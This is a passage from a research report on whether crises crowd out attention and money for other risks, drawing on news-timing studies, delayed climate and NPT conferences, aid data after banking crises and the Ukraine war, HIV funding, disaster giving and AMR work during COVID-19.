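In an earlier version of the article, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) compared daily records of deadly Israeli and Palestinian attacks from 2000 to 2011 with a calendar of events that predictably dominate American news, such as presidential elections and the football World Cup. Israeli forces carried out deadly attacks on 53.2% of the days with such events and 38.7% of other days. After they adjusted for the season, the year and recent Palestinian attacks, the gap was 11 percentage points, and the death toll was about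 one and a half times as high on the days with major events. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

Further results suggest that the timing was deliberate. The relationship held for attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, but not for those with light weapons. It was also absent for targeted killings of militant leaders, which the army can rarely postpone. Israeli attacks did not become more common when unpredictable disasters in the United States filled the news.

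This last result suggests that governments have little chance to time a complicated operation to coincide with a sudden crisis, but smaller acts need less planning. Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, recalls that on the afternoon of 11 September 2001 Jo Moore, a British political adviser, suggested to her superiors that they release any bad news they hoped the public would miss. A long crisis might also give officials time to plan, since they can expect it to dominate the news for months.

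Durante and Zhuravskaya could not tell whether busy news increased the total number of attacks or only moved them to different days. The same uncertainty applies to crowding out, because officials may later do the work they put off during a crisis.

Legislators appear to respond even to unexpected events. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018), in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, examined 1,525 bills that reached a final vote in the US House of Representatives between 2005 and 2017, and 200 US natural disasters. When a disaster struck, political coverage on the evening news fell by about 0.6 minutes, from an average of roughly nine, and stayed lower for about three days.

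Members of the House already tended to vote with the interest groups that gave them the most money. On the day of a disaster and the day after, the correlation between donations and votes more than doubled. This also happened among members from states the disaster had not hit, so damage at home does not explain it. Members became more likely to vote for bills their donors supported and against bills their donors opposed, whereas a general wish to pass emergency aid would have shifted all their votes in the same direction. The House leadership did not seem to be rushing through controversial bills either, because neither the number of votes nor the donations behind them jumped.

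Members may have felt freer to follow views they shared with their donors, so Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that donors bought these votes. The effect began to fade after the second day. Large foreign disasters hardly reduced political coverage, so a crisis abroad may leave legislators under almost as much scrutiny as before. Negotiations on climate change or nuclear weapons take years, so a two-day distraction would matter only if it coincided with a decisive vote.

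### Two conferences that COVID-19 delayed

Officials' time is harder to study than news airtime because few governments record how their diplomats spend the day. Postponed meetings are one visible sign of lost time. COVID-19 delayed two major meetings, the COP26 climate conference and the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and commits its members to pursue disarmament.

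COP26 was due to bring more than 20,000 people to Glasgow in November 2020. In April 2020, its organisers moved it to 2021. In *COP26 Postponed* (2020), the UN's climate body gave reasons that included more time to prepare and a chance for all countries to focus on the issues. In June, it also moved the preparatory talks in Bonn to 2021 because of travel restrictions and German health rules.

The clearest harm from postponing the Glasgow climate conference was a one-year delay to decisions that governments had failed to reach in Madrid in 2019. These included rules for international carbon markets under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development noted in *Glasgow Climate Change Conference Postponed Until 2021*. Governments agreed on those rules in Glasgow in November 2021.

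Work continued in the meantime. The UN climate body held a series of online events in June 2020 (UNFCCC, 2020), and Chile, which had presided over the Madrid talks, said it would keep pressing countries for stronger national plans. The UK Government expected the later date to let Britain and Italy use their G7 and G20 presidencies to raise ambitions.

The one-year delay may even have helped the conference achieve more. The conference was originally due to open a few days after the United States formally left the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020. By the time it met, a new president had brought the country back into the agreement.

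The delay to the NPT review conference seems to have done more harm. The treaty's 191 member states normally review it every five years, and the conference was due to open in April 2020. It was postponed first to 2021 and then to January 2022. Kimball (2022), in *NPT Review Conference Again Delayed*, reports that COVID-19 cases surged days before the new opening date and UN officials said they could not safely support a month-long meeting in person. The member states moved the conference to August, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February, before it could meet.

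Russia then blocked the conference's final document, objecting to its treatment of Ukrainian nuclear plants under Russian control. Nearly every other state was willing to accept the text, according to Wan's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The document would have committed the nuclear-armed members to regular talks on their nuclear doctrines and to arrangements for preventing crises. Russia and the United States would also have promised to negotiate a successor to New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

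If the conference had met in January 2022, it would have avoided the dispute over the war in Ukraine, which had not yet started. On 3 January the leaders of the five nuclear-armed members, including Russia, jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. But without the pandemic the conference would have met in April 2020, when some other obstacles were larger than they were by August 2022. The 2015 conference had failed over a proposed zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Some analysts think that separate meetings on the zone in 2019 and 2021 eased that dispute, and the second meeting took place during the delay. The delay also led to a new dispute at the conference, over a 2021 agreement to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines.

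Wan notes that expectations for the 2022 NPT review conference were low even before the invasion of Ukraine. The next conference, in May 2026, also failed. The Arms Control Association reports in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the United States insisted on a passage about Iran's nuclear programme that Iran would not accept. Goodman observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. The pandemic delayed the 2022 conference until after the war in Ukraine had begun, but the conference might well have failed on its original date.

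Preparation suffered less than the conference. A preparatory committee had begun its three sessions in 2017, and the organisers kept issuing letters and information notes during the delay. In 2022 the member states shortened the next review cycle from five years to four to make up some of the lost time. They also skipped the usual two-year pause before preparations resumed.

Both conferences were delayed mainly because large meetings could spread the virus. A financial crash or a distant war would not make it unsafe to meet, though it might call ministers away. The two delays are therefore better evidence about pandemics than about crises in general.

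### Why treaties are less exposed than emergency aid

The relief decisions that Eisensee and Strömberg studied were unusually easy for other news to displace, because no relief was sent unless an ambassador chose to act, usually within weeks. The climate convention and the NPT have agreed procedures and regular meetings, which go ahead unless governments decide to postpone them. If governments do postpone a meeting, they come under pressure to name a new date. The climate convention also has a permanent secretariat that can continue technical work when ministers are busy.

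None of these studies directly compares emergency aid with treaty work, so the difference in how much competing news affects them is an inference. It fits one pattern in the relief data, where news coverage mattered most for borderline disasters and very little for those certain to receive help. In treaty work, the borderline cases are likely to be new funds, voluntary pledges and subjects that have no regular meeting yet. Summits between leaders, such as the Trump–Xi meeting delayed in 2026, also have no treaty schedule to protect them.

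The news has also changed. Eisensee and Strömberg's data end in 2002, when Americans got most of their national and international news from television and a half-hour bulletin had room for only a few stories. Websites have no such limit, but climate posts on social media fell steeply in 2020, which suggests that one crisis can displace another subject even when space is unlimited.

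## Does paying for one crisis take money from other risks?

Spending is better recorded than officials' time, especially spending on foreign aid. The OECD has figures for what its main donors gave in every year since 1960. Aid pays for much of the work on epidemics in poor countries, and for some of the work on climate change and drug-resistant infections. A government looking for savings may cut aid early because the people it helps cannot vote in donor countries.

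In the hypothetical fund with five risks, the loss depended on whether donors added new money, moved money from other causes or had less to give. A real crisis can have all three effects in turn. A government might borrow in the first year, take money from other programmes in the second and make general cuts years later.

### Aid after banking crises

A banking crisis in a donor country affects aid mainly by making the donor poorer. In *Will this time be different?*, Green (2010) describes how one might expect this to happen: the state goes into debt to bail out its banks, ministers compete for the remaining money, and aid gets less.

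Dang, Knack and Rogers (2009), in *International aid and financial crises in donor countries*, used data on 24 donors from 1977 to 2007 to estimate how banking crises in donor countries affect aid. In most of their estimates, a crisis left a country's aid 20–25% lower than it would otherwise have been, and aid reached its lowest point about ten years after the crisis began. This loss was in addition to the effect of lower national income. When a donor's income was 1% lower, its aid was about 3% lower. A later version with data up to 2010 (Dang, Knack and Rogers, 2013) raised the estimated loss from a banking crisis to 28% or more.

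These losses are relative to a world without the crisis, so they can occur even while aid is rising. Total aid from all donors kept rising through the 2008 financial crisis and dipped only in 2011–12.

Several of the crises in the early data happened in the Nordic countries around 1991. From peak to trough, aid fell by 10% in Norway, 17% in Sweden and 62% in Finland. Sweden took six years to return to its earlier level and Norway nine, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), and Finland still had not by 2009. But the Cold War had just ended, removing one of the main reasons for giving aid, and many countries were cutting it anyway, as the Center for Global Development's *Does Aid Crash During Crises?* (2009) points out. To account for this, the economist Emmanuel Frot compared donors that had a crisis with donors that did not, and still found that crisis countries' aid budgets fell by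 about 5% a year after the crisis ended.

A later study, *The Impacts of Donor Financial Crises* (Mascarenhas, 2025), weakens the case considerably. Mascarenhas first repeated the analysis for 1977–2010 and also found a statistically significant fall in aid. When she extended the data to 2018, adding eight years after the global financial crisis, the fall in total aid was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

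She then separated aid that donors give directly to other countries from aid that they give through bodies such as the UN and the World Bank. Direct aid showed no clear fall. Aid through international bodies did, and her estimate for it takes this form, where t is the number of years since the crisis began:

change in the logarithm of aid ≈ −0.0133t + 0.0004t²

The first term lowers aid every year, and the second gradually offsets that fall. Aid is lowest after 0.0133 ÷ (2 × 0.0004) ≈ 17 years, at about 11% below where it would have been. The true loss may be greater, because in the same model a low budget one year also lowers the next year's, which would increase the fall to roughly a sixth.

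Mascarenhas suggests that governments short of money protect the aid they can use for their own strategic interests. Consistent with this, donors required recipients to spend more of the direct aid on the donor's own goods and services after a crisis. If she is right, a financial crisis is worse for joint institutions than for aid in general, which would hurt international work on shared dangers. But the evidence for this difference is suggestive at best, because she did not test it directly and the margins of error of the two estimates overlap. Also, 21 of the 24 donors had a banking crisis at some point in the period, which left only three unaffected countries for comparison.

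### Did HIV money displace other health aid?

Health aid grew quickly while donors were responding to HIV/AIDS, which makes crowding out much harder to detect. Jeremy Shiffman's 2008 article *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* reports that HIV's share of health aid rose from about 5% in 1992–93 to about 30% in 2003–05. Over the same period, total health aid roughly quadrupled after inflation, from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion. Funding for other infectious diseases and for health systems also grew, though far more slowly than funding for HIV. Only family planning received less than before.

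The Center for Global Development's *Is Donor Spending on AIDS a "Gross Misallocation of Resources"?* (2008) explains why these figures cannot settle the matter. Without the alarm over AIDS, donors might have spent the same money on other diseases, or they might never have given it. An example with invented totals, using the shares that Shiffman found, shows how much depends on the answer:

| | Total health aid | HIV/AIDS | Everything else |
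|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| After | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| Without the alarm, if donors would have given as much anyway | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| Without the alarm, if donors would have given half as much | 200 | 10 | 190 |

Funding for other health problems rose from 95 to 280. If donors would have given those problems 400 without HIV, they lost 120 because of it. If donors would have given only 200, they gained 80 from the concern about HIV. Budget records can't show which is true, because they would be identical in both cases.

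In *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011) compared health aid to 44 countries between 1991 and 2007 to test whether countries that received more HIV money then received less for other health problems. They measured aid in dollars rather than shares, because when one disease's share rises, the others' combined share must fall even if every budget is growing. Their model also allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year.

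When a country's HIV aid rose by 10%, its aid for general health services fell by about 0.9% in the same year. Aid for tuberculosis did not fall. Lordan and colleagues were not surprised by this, since people with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis and donors have reason to fund the two together. The effects disappeared in countries where no more than 1% of adults had HIV.

Their most alarming estimate is that a 1% rise in a country's HIV aid led to an 11% fall in its malaria aid the following year. This is too large to believe. It implies that a 10% rise in HIV aid would cut a country's malaria aid by nearly two thirds within a year, and HIV budgets were growing much faster than that. An estimate this extreme suggests a problem with the model, so it is weak evidence that malaria aid fell at all. The small effect on general health services is more credible.

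In contrast, *‘Show me the money’*, a later analysis of American health aid from 1995 to 2019, suggests that HIV money was additional, because it rose along with total health aid. However, the shares for health systems and reproductive health fell. The analysis also reports that Rwanda received $47 million for HIV, which about 3% of its people had, and $18 million for malaria, its leading cause of death. A Rwandan government report called this a gross misallocation. That complaint may well have been justified, but it doesn't show that donors would otherwise have spent the HIV money on malaria.

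Although HIV had been the favoured cause, HIV funding from most donor governments other than the United States has fallen by 50% since 2011, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*.

Whether donors paid for the COVID-19 response by taking money from other work is also disputed. Total aid grew by 15% between 2019 and 2021, largely because of health spending, but Smith and colleagues report that donors did move some money from other work in 2020. The ONE Campaign's *the troubling hidden trend in health aid* argues that donors moved money within their budgets, at the expense of other health work, rather than spending more overall. That claim is too strong for aid as a whole.

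### Ukraine, refugees and rearmament

Aid has often grown during crises. It rose by 38% across the oil shocks of 1973–79, for example. The early response to the war in Ukraine followed the same pattern. Aid to the country rose from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023 and lifted total aid by a fifth, according to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026). The growth then stopped. The figures below come from the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), and show changes after inflation:

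| Year | Change in total aid | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +4.0% | −4.1% |
| 2021 | +8.1% | +6.3% |
| 2022 | +16.8% | +3.3% |
| 2023 | +1.0% | +1.8% |
| 2024 | −6.1% | +1.8% |
| 2025 | −23.1% | +1.7% |

Aid rose in 2020, when economies shrank, and fell in 2024 and 2025, when they grew, so donors did not cut aid simply because they had become poorer. The 2025 fall was the largest on record and left total aid at $174.3 billion. The OECD expects aid to fall another 6.9% in 2026. It would rise by 1.4% if donors kept giving the same share of national income as in 2025.

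Even while the total was growing, donors' direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 7.2% between 2021 and 2024, and their direct aid to the least developed countries fell by 12%. Some of that money may have gone to Ukraine. But international organisations increased their grants and cheap loans to both groups over the same years, and some donors presented the fall in direct aid as a deliberate shift towards funding those organisations.

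Spending on refugees had a more direct effect. Governments can count the cost of supporting refugees in their first year as foreign aid, even though the money never leaves the country. These costs peaked at about $36 billion in today's money in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. They were still $23 billion in 2025, or 13.2% of all aid. They reduce aid to other countries if the government has fixed its aid budget as a share of national income. Britain had fixed its budget this way, and refugee costs took up more than a quarter of its aid in 2022 and 2023. The Treasury added money, but it covered only part of the cost.

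The United States accounted for three quarters of the fall in aid in 2025, having cut its own aid by 56.9%. The Trump administration objected to much of the aid programme itself and closed the agency that ran it. It was not cutting other aid to pay for Ukraine, since American aid to Ukraine fell by 91%. The war therefore does not explain most of the total fall. Aid from all the other donors together fell by roughly 8–9%.

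The strongest evidence that rearmament displaced aid comes from Britain. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that defence spending would rise to 2.5% of national output by 2027, paid for by cutting aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. The government therefore named the source of the money, which researchers usually have to infer. Without the rise in defence spending, the government might still have cut aid for some other purpose, because it was under pressure to limit borrowing. The full cut does not apply until 2027, so it can explain only part of the 10.8% fall in British aid in 2025. The OECD attributes that fall mainly to lower direct aid, including spending on refugees and humanitarian relief.

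In other countries the link is less direct. The OECD lists pressure to spend more on defence among the reasons for aid cuts, alongside efforts to reduce deficits and a shift towards domestic priorities, but does not estimate how much each contributed. EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026) reports that world military spending has reached a record $2.9 trillion. That is about 17 times the aid total, so cutting aid can pay for only a small part of rearmament, though it can still badly damage health programmes.

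Spending on a crisis can also look as if it displaces other aid when it doesn't. In 2025 Ukraine received $44.9 billion in aid from the donors and EU institutions, compared with $29.2 billion for all of sub-Saharan Africa. But $20.4 billion of Ukraine's total came through a G7 loan scheme that relies on income from frozen Russian assets, so donors could not simply have spent that money on African clinics.

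### Do disaster appeals take donations from other causes?

Research suggests that private donors, who are not bound by a government budget, often respond to an emergency by giving more in total. *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2021) used American tax records to study giving after deadly tornadoes. Households more than 20 miles from a tornado's path, which had not suffered damage, together gave over $1 million more for each person killed. Charities in those areas did not lose donations, and the results rule out a loss to other causes of more than about 16 cents for each extra dollar given.

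In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) studied British donors around major disaster appeals. The appeals raised total giving and changed when people gave to other charities, but did not reduce those gifts overall. Data from only the first few weeks could therefore make a change in timing look like a gain or a loss in giving.

*Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, 2020) found displacement between charity and politics rather than between charities. It tracked donations in American counties for six weeks after large natural disasters abroad, which make a good natural experiment because Americans see them in the news but aren't made poorer by them. Donations to the American Red Cross rose by 28.9%, and donations to political campaigns fell by 7.4%. Neither had changed in the two weeks before a disaster.

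The effect also ran in reverse, with political advertising reducing donations to the Red Cross. Similar households in neighbouring counties saw different amounts of political advertising because they were in different television markets. In counties where advertising spending was twice as high, political donations were about 9% higher and Red Cross donations were 0.8% lower.

Shopping did not fall after foreign disasters, which suggests that people were not simply short of cash. Yildirim and colleagues think that some people give to both charity and politics to feel that they have helped society, and that these people may keep a single mental budget for both.

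Their online experiment with 3,000 people indicates how large that overlap is. Participants could give money to the Red Cross, give it to a political candidate or keep it. A reminder of the Red Cross's mission raised charitable giving by 4.58 percentage points and lowered political giving by 1.82. About 40% of the increase came out of political donations, and the rest was money people would otherwise have kept. An earlier study by Barış Yörük found that charitable and political giving rise together, but it relied on differences in tax rates, which may also reflect differences in wealth or generosity.

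These findings are compatible, since a regular gift to a cancer charity may continue by standing order whatever is in the news, while a political donation is more often a fresh decision. An organisation working on catastrophic risks probably has fairly safe funding during an emergency if it has many committed donors, but it may be competing with the Red Cross for donations if it depends on occasional appeals to people who want to improve the world in general.

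### Which budgets are most exposed

A crisis is most likely to take money from other risks when budgets are fixed, and new money can become scarce within a few years. The OECD surveyed donors about the Middle East crisis that began in February 2026. Most did not expect it to change their total aid that year, although many of the same governments had provided billions for Ukraine four years earlier. A handful said they would move humanitarian money to the region or protect what was already there, and none reported new measures to help developing countries with the economic damage.

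A weak economy adds to the danger, but budgets may look safe in the years just after a crash because emergency borrowing is still supporting them. If the estimates for banking crises are roughly right, the worst losses come a decade or more later, when few people still connect them with the crisis.

Long-term commitments offer some protection against cuts. In 2025 core funding for UN bodies fell by 27%, mostly because the United States cut its contribution by 87%. Funding rose by 6.4% for the World Bank and by 11.9% for regional development banks, which were still receiving money that donors had promised several years earlier. Such promises are more likely to delay cuts than to prevent them, and the OECD expects World Bank funding to fall by 6.3% in 2026.

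A cause that relies on one or two donors can lose funding even if nobody decides to cut that cause. The OECD expects health aid to fall by 29–46% between 2024 and 2026, more than any other sector, and malaria aid by up to 60%. These projections mostly assume that each donor keeps dividing its aid between causes as it did in 2024. Health aid falls the most largely because its biggest donors are cutting their total aid the most. Under the same projections, the Democratic Republic of the Congo would lose 47% of its health aid and Uganda 54%. Both countries were fighting an Ebola outbreak when the OECD published the figures in June 2026.

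## What happened to work on drug-resistant infections after COVID-19?

Aid totals show when money leaves a cause, but not whether a crisis took away the people and equipment. Work on antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is a good place to look for those losses, because few dangers have more in common with a pandemic. AMR occurs when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. Resistant bacteria directly killed an estimated 1.14 million people in 2021, as Chandler, Abbas and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections for the Future of AMR Surveillance and AMR Action*.

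Many hospitals rely on the same small team to track resistant bacteria, advise doctors on antibiotics and contain outbreaks. Laboratory machines that detect resistance genes can also detect a coronavirus. The World Health Organization leads much of the international work on both drug resistance and pandemics. If crises crowd out work on related risks, COVID-19 should have badly disrupted work on drug-resistant infections. That work was also well placed to benefit, since a laboratory built for a pandemic can later test for resistant bacteria. Both effects would probably be weaker for a danger that has less in common with a pandemic, such as nuclear war.

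### AMR before the pandemic

AMR had been getting more international attention for five years when COVID-19 arrived. In 2015, WHO's member states endorsed a global action plan, which called on each country to write its own. In 2016, at the UN General Assembly's first high-level meeting on AMR, governments adopted a political declaration promising "adequate, predictable and sustained" funding for the national plans. But the declaration set no measurable funding target and made nobody responsible for raising the money, as Åkerfeldt, Sjöblom and Aagaard (2025) point out in *Unlocking AMR Financing*, a brief for the campaign network ReAct.

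The same year, a British review led by the economist Jim O'Neill warned that AMR could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 if governments did not act. The UK set up the Fleming Fund to carry out the review's recommendations, particularly by helping poorer countries collect data on resistance. Between 2017 and 2019, the number of countries sending such data to WHO's surveillance system, GLASS, rose from 22 to 66. In June 2019, three international agencies opened a trust fund for AMR with a target of $70 million. WHO had also named AMR a priority for 2020, according to *Antimicrobial resistance and COVID-19*, a review from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine.

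Many of the national programmes behind this progress were already short of money and staff. *Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System on the African continent* includes feedback on 2017–2019 from 11 countries and two WHO regional offices, which reported too little money, too few trained people and a lack of computer tools. The official responsible for a country's data often had other duties, which could delay reporting even without an emergency.

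### Staff and equipment moved to COVID-19

The broadest evidence from the pandemic's first year comes from a survey by a network of institutes that support WHO's work on AMR. Between October and December 2020, Tomczyk, Taylor and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the official responsible for GLASS in each of the 98 countries then enrolled. They received answers from 73 countries (*Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2021).

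Sixty-seven percent of the countries said they were less able to work with existing partners on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), and 60% were less able to form new partnerships. The national body that coordinates AMR work had less oversight of it in 63% of the countries. About 70% had fewer nurses and doctors available for AMR work, and a similar share were less able to train laboratory staff. National funding for AMR had fallen in only 41%.

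The losses of money and supplies depended heavily on income:

| Reported a decrease in | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| National funding for AMR | 9 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 3 of 27 |
| Laboratory supplies | 11 of 11 | 17 of 31 | 11 of 26 |

High-income countries usually kept their funding for work on drug-resistant infections but sometimes lost staff. One reported that most of its microbiologists and epidemiologists had moved to COVID-19 testing. Another sequenced fewer resistant bacteria because the machines were reserved for the coronavirus and only half the team worked at a time. In one low-income country, the work had depended on a small grant from the local WHO office, and both the grant and the work stopped.

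Some of the disruption came from lockdowns rather than from a decision to put COVID-19 first. Curfews stopped partners from meeting, and import restrictions delayed supplies. Planned operations fell in 91% of countries, and two thirds of countries received fewer requests to test patients' samples for bacteria. A protected budget for work on drug-resistant infections would have done little to prevent these disruptions.

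The survey has serious weaknesses as a measure of how large the pandemic's effects were. To report the impact of COVID-19, officials had to judge what the year would have been like without it. They described changes as "moderate" or "large" rather than giving amounts, and Tomczyk and colleagues warn that some may not have consulted other experts or known enough about conditions in their own country. People who run AMR programmes also have a reason to stress how much those programmes need support. The specific accounts of idle machines and reassigned staff are more convincing than the percentages.

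Other sources describe the same kinds of loss. Boehme, Sia and colleagues (2022) worked at the laboratory that coordinates AMR surveillance in the Philippines. In *Operational challenges of the Philippine Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance Program*, they report that the pandemic response took staff, facilities and money from both their laboratory and the hospitals that supplied its data. *Beyond the Pandemic*, a review of efforts to use antibiotics carefully, cites an informal Twitter poll from 2020 in which 79% of hospital infection-control staff said they spent more than three quarters of their time on COVID-19. This is weak evidence, but the figure is plausible for that year.

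Governments also assess their own progress on AMR in a regular international survey. In one round during the pandemic, more than 90% of the 163 participating countries said that COVID-19 had impeded their national plans, according to *Global survey shows more countries addressing antimicrobial resistance*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Jack and Smith (2022) analysed the self-assessments for the Financial Times in *Pandemic holds back fight against antibiotic resistance* and found that countries had less funding for AMR, had put off training and awareness campaigns, and were collecting less data.

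The 90% figure measures how widespread the disruption was, but not how much it mattered. In the same round, 86% of countries had a national plan, but only 20% were monitoring its implementation. When a plan is hardly being carried out, a pandemic can delay it without changing much in hospitals.

### Research and new drugs

There is less evidence on how much AMR research the pandemic displaced. In *Antimicrobial Resistance as a Global Health Threat*, Cameron, Esiovwa and colleagues (2022) conclude that COVID-19 dominated global health research and disrupted the response to related threats. They reviewed policy literature rather than counting delayed projects. The WHO network's survey provides more direct evidence on laboratory work. It found that 46% of responding countries were less able to carry out molecular testing for AMR.

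The shortage of new antibiotics began long before the pandemic. Companies earn little from a new antibiotic because doctors use it sparingly to slow resistance and patients take it only briefly. Many large drug companies had therefore stopped developing antibiotics. CIDRAP's *Antibiotic development, stewardship advocates see window of opportunity* reports that in 2021 WHO counted 26 antibiotics in clinical trials and judged them insufficient against the most dangerous resistant bacteria.

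Some investment in treating drug-resistant infections continued during the pandemic. In July 2020, more than 20 drug companies launched the AMR Action Fund, which aimed to invest over $1 billion in small firms and bring two to four new antibiotics to market by 2030. The pandemic probably didn't prompt the fund, because the companies must have been planning one of that size before COVID-19, but it didn't stop them from launching it.

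### Did the pandemic make resistance worse?

COVID-19 displaced work on AMR and also changed the danger from it. About three quarters of hospital patients with COVID-19 received antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus, although reviews estimated that fewer than one in ten also had a bacterial or fungal infection. Unnecessary use of antibiotics gives resistant bacteria an advantage over others. But handwashing, fewer planned operations and less international travel gave bacteria fewer chances to spread.

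More than six months into the pandemic, *Antimicrobial resistance and COVID-19* could not determine which effect was larger. In the WHO network's survey, 13 of the 35 countries that answered reported more hospital infections with bacteria resistant to several drugs, but most countries did not yet have complete data. Disrupted surveillance made the overall effect harder to measure. Laboratories were testing fewer patients, who were sicker than usual, so resistance rates from 2020 are difficult to compare with those from earlier years.

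### What AMR work gained

The pandemic also brought improvements that AMR programmes had wanted for years. In the WHO network's survey, 80% of countries said staff were cleaning their hands more reliably, and 71% said they were better able to train staff in infection control. One lower-middle-income country said its laboratory network was stronger and decision makers now understood why laboratories mattered. Another middle-income country had secured extra money for AMR. New partnerships became easier to form in 15% of countries, which suggests that a crisis can bring some organisations together while keeping others apart.

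Money raised for COVID-19 later paid for AMR work. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, repurposed part of its emergency COVID-19 scheme and approved more than $74 million of AMR projects for 2023–25. In the six years to September 2025, donors committed only about $35 million, roughly half as much, to the trust fund created specifically for AMR.

The Pandemic Fund, which began in 2022 with the support of the G20, may have added more. It has granted $885 million to 47 projects in 75 countries. The fund reports that over 95% of the projects in its first round address AMR, mainly by improving surveillance and laboratories. But under its strategy, progress on AMR is a side benefit of preparing for pandemics. Åkerfeldt and colleagues also caution that it is not yet clear how much recent grants will lead to action in countries.

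Campaigners also hoped that living through COVID-19 would make the public care more about drug-resistant infections. "Everyone knows now what happens when you get an untreatable infection," the pharmacist Debbie Goff told CIDRAP in 2021, though she warned that people were tired of hearing about the pandemic. American lawmakers had introduced the PASTEUR Act, which would have the government pay between $750 million and $3 billion over ten years for access to an important new antibiotic, regardless of how much doctors used it. One of the bill's sponsors cited the pandemic as a reason to act. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was vivid and a solution was ready, but that Congress ended without voting on the bill.

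Many of the improvements hospitals made in hygiene during the pandemic did not last, according to Sarah Paulin-Deschenaux, a technical officer in WHO's AMR department. She said in late 2025 that infection control had political support and money during the pandemic, but that "priorities shifted, financing shifted". Health Policy Watch's *Infection Prevention and Control Falters Post-Pandemic* reports that only 34% of countries had nationwide infection-control programmes. In the self-assessments made during the pandemic, 35% had national programmes that they were carrying out and regularly evaluating. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a lasting gain.

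### From the 2024 declaration to Abuja

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly held a second high-level meeting on AMR, and the declaration it adopted was much more specific than the one from 2016. Governments agreed to:

- reduce deaths associated with bacterial AMR by 10% by 2030;
- raise $100 million to help countries start carrying out their plans, so that at least 60% have funded plans by 2030;
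- ask four international agencies to set up an independent panel on the evidence.

Deaths "associated with" AMR are those in which the patient had a resistant infection, whether or not the resistance killed them. There were about 4.7 million in 2021, so a 10% reduction would mean nearly half a million fewer a year. Negotiators dropped a proposed target to cut antibiotic use in farming and food production by 30%, under industry pressure that had nothing to do with COVID-19.

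The declaration suggests that the pandemic did not push AMR off the diplomatic agenda for long, but carrying out the declaration has been harder than agreeing on it. Ten priority measures would cost $46 billion a year worldwide, according to an analysis for the Global Leaders Group on AMR, an advisory body of politicians and experts. The $100 million is about 0.2% of that. It is meant to attract other funding rather than cover the whole cost, but a year after the declaration the trust fund was still at half of its original $70 million target.

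Some of what the declaration promised now exists. On 23 May 2026, WHO's member states adopted a new global action plan for 2026–2036 (WHO's *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026)), as the declaration required. The plan is not legally binding. The four agencies launched the evidence panel on 7 December at a ministerial conference in Abuja, Nigeria. AllAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the agencies still have to choose the panel's 30 experts and set up its secretariat in Nairobi, and hope to hold its first full meeting in 2027.

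The Abuja conference was delayed. In May 2026, governments still expected it to take place in June, according to Down To Earth's *79th world health assembly pushes for stronger global action on antimicrobial resistance*. The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was under way in June, and the conference's official website, *5th Global Ministerial Conference on Antimicrobial Resistance*, has a page of Ebola guidance, but neither fact establishes why the organisers changed the date. According to the website, 1,861 people from 76 countries registered, 1,439 of them from Nigeria.

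Just before the conference, Fletcher (2026) reported in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* that action was far behind the 2024 commitments. The UN bodies leading the work were short of money and had uncertain leadership. Under the conference's draft agreement, the Abuja Compact, governments would recommit to the 2024 goals and include AMR in their ordinary budgets.

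### The end of the Fleming Fund

The UK's Fleming Fund, one of the main supporters of AMR surveillance, closed in 2026 while ministers were preparing new commitments. Over a decade, it had invested up to £498 million. It equipped laboratories and trained their staff across 25 countries, and helped more than 20 countries develop national plans or systems for managing AMR. It also paid for international databases on resistance and drug use in animals. It invested an average of about £50 million a year, more than the AMR trust fund had raised in total by September 2025.

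Chandler and colleagues credit the fund with significant improvements in surveillance. Many of them worked for the fund or alongside it, and they say their paper is not an independent evaluation. They place the closure in the context of historic cuts to foreign aid, and observe that surveillance is harder to defend than hospital beds or medicines when money is short.

After ten years, the programme might have ended or shrunk anyway. But if the aid cuts did close it, COVID-19 was probably not the crisis responsible. The British government had cut aid to pay for defence, so the laboratories may have lost their funding because of the war in Ukraine and the rearmament that followed.

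### Crowding out, an old shortage or later cuts?

COVID-19 probably caused most of the disruption to AMR work in 2020 and 2021. The losses came suddenly, affected countries at every level of income and had obvious mechanisms, such as the transfer of staff. It is hard to see why so many countries would otherwise have lost the use of their microbiologists and laboratory supplies in the same year.

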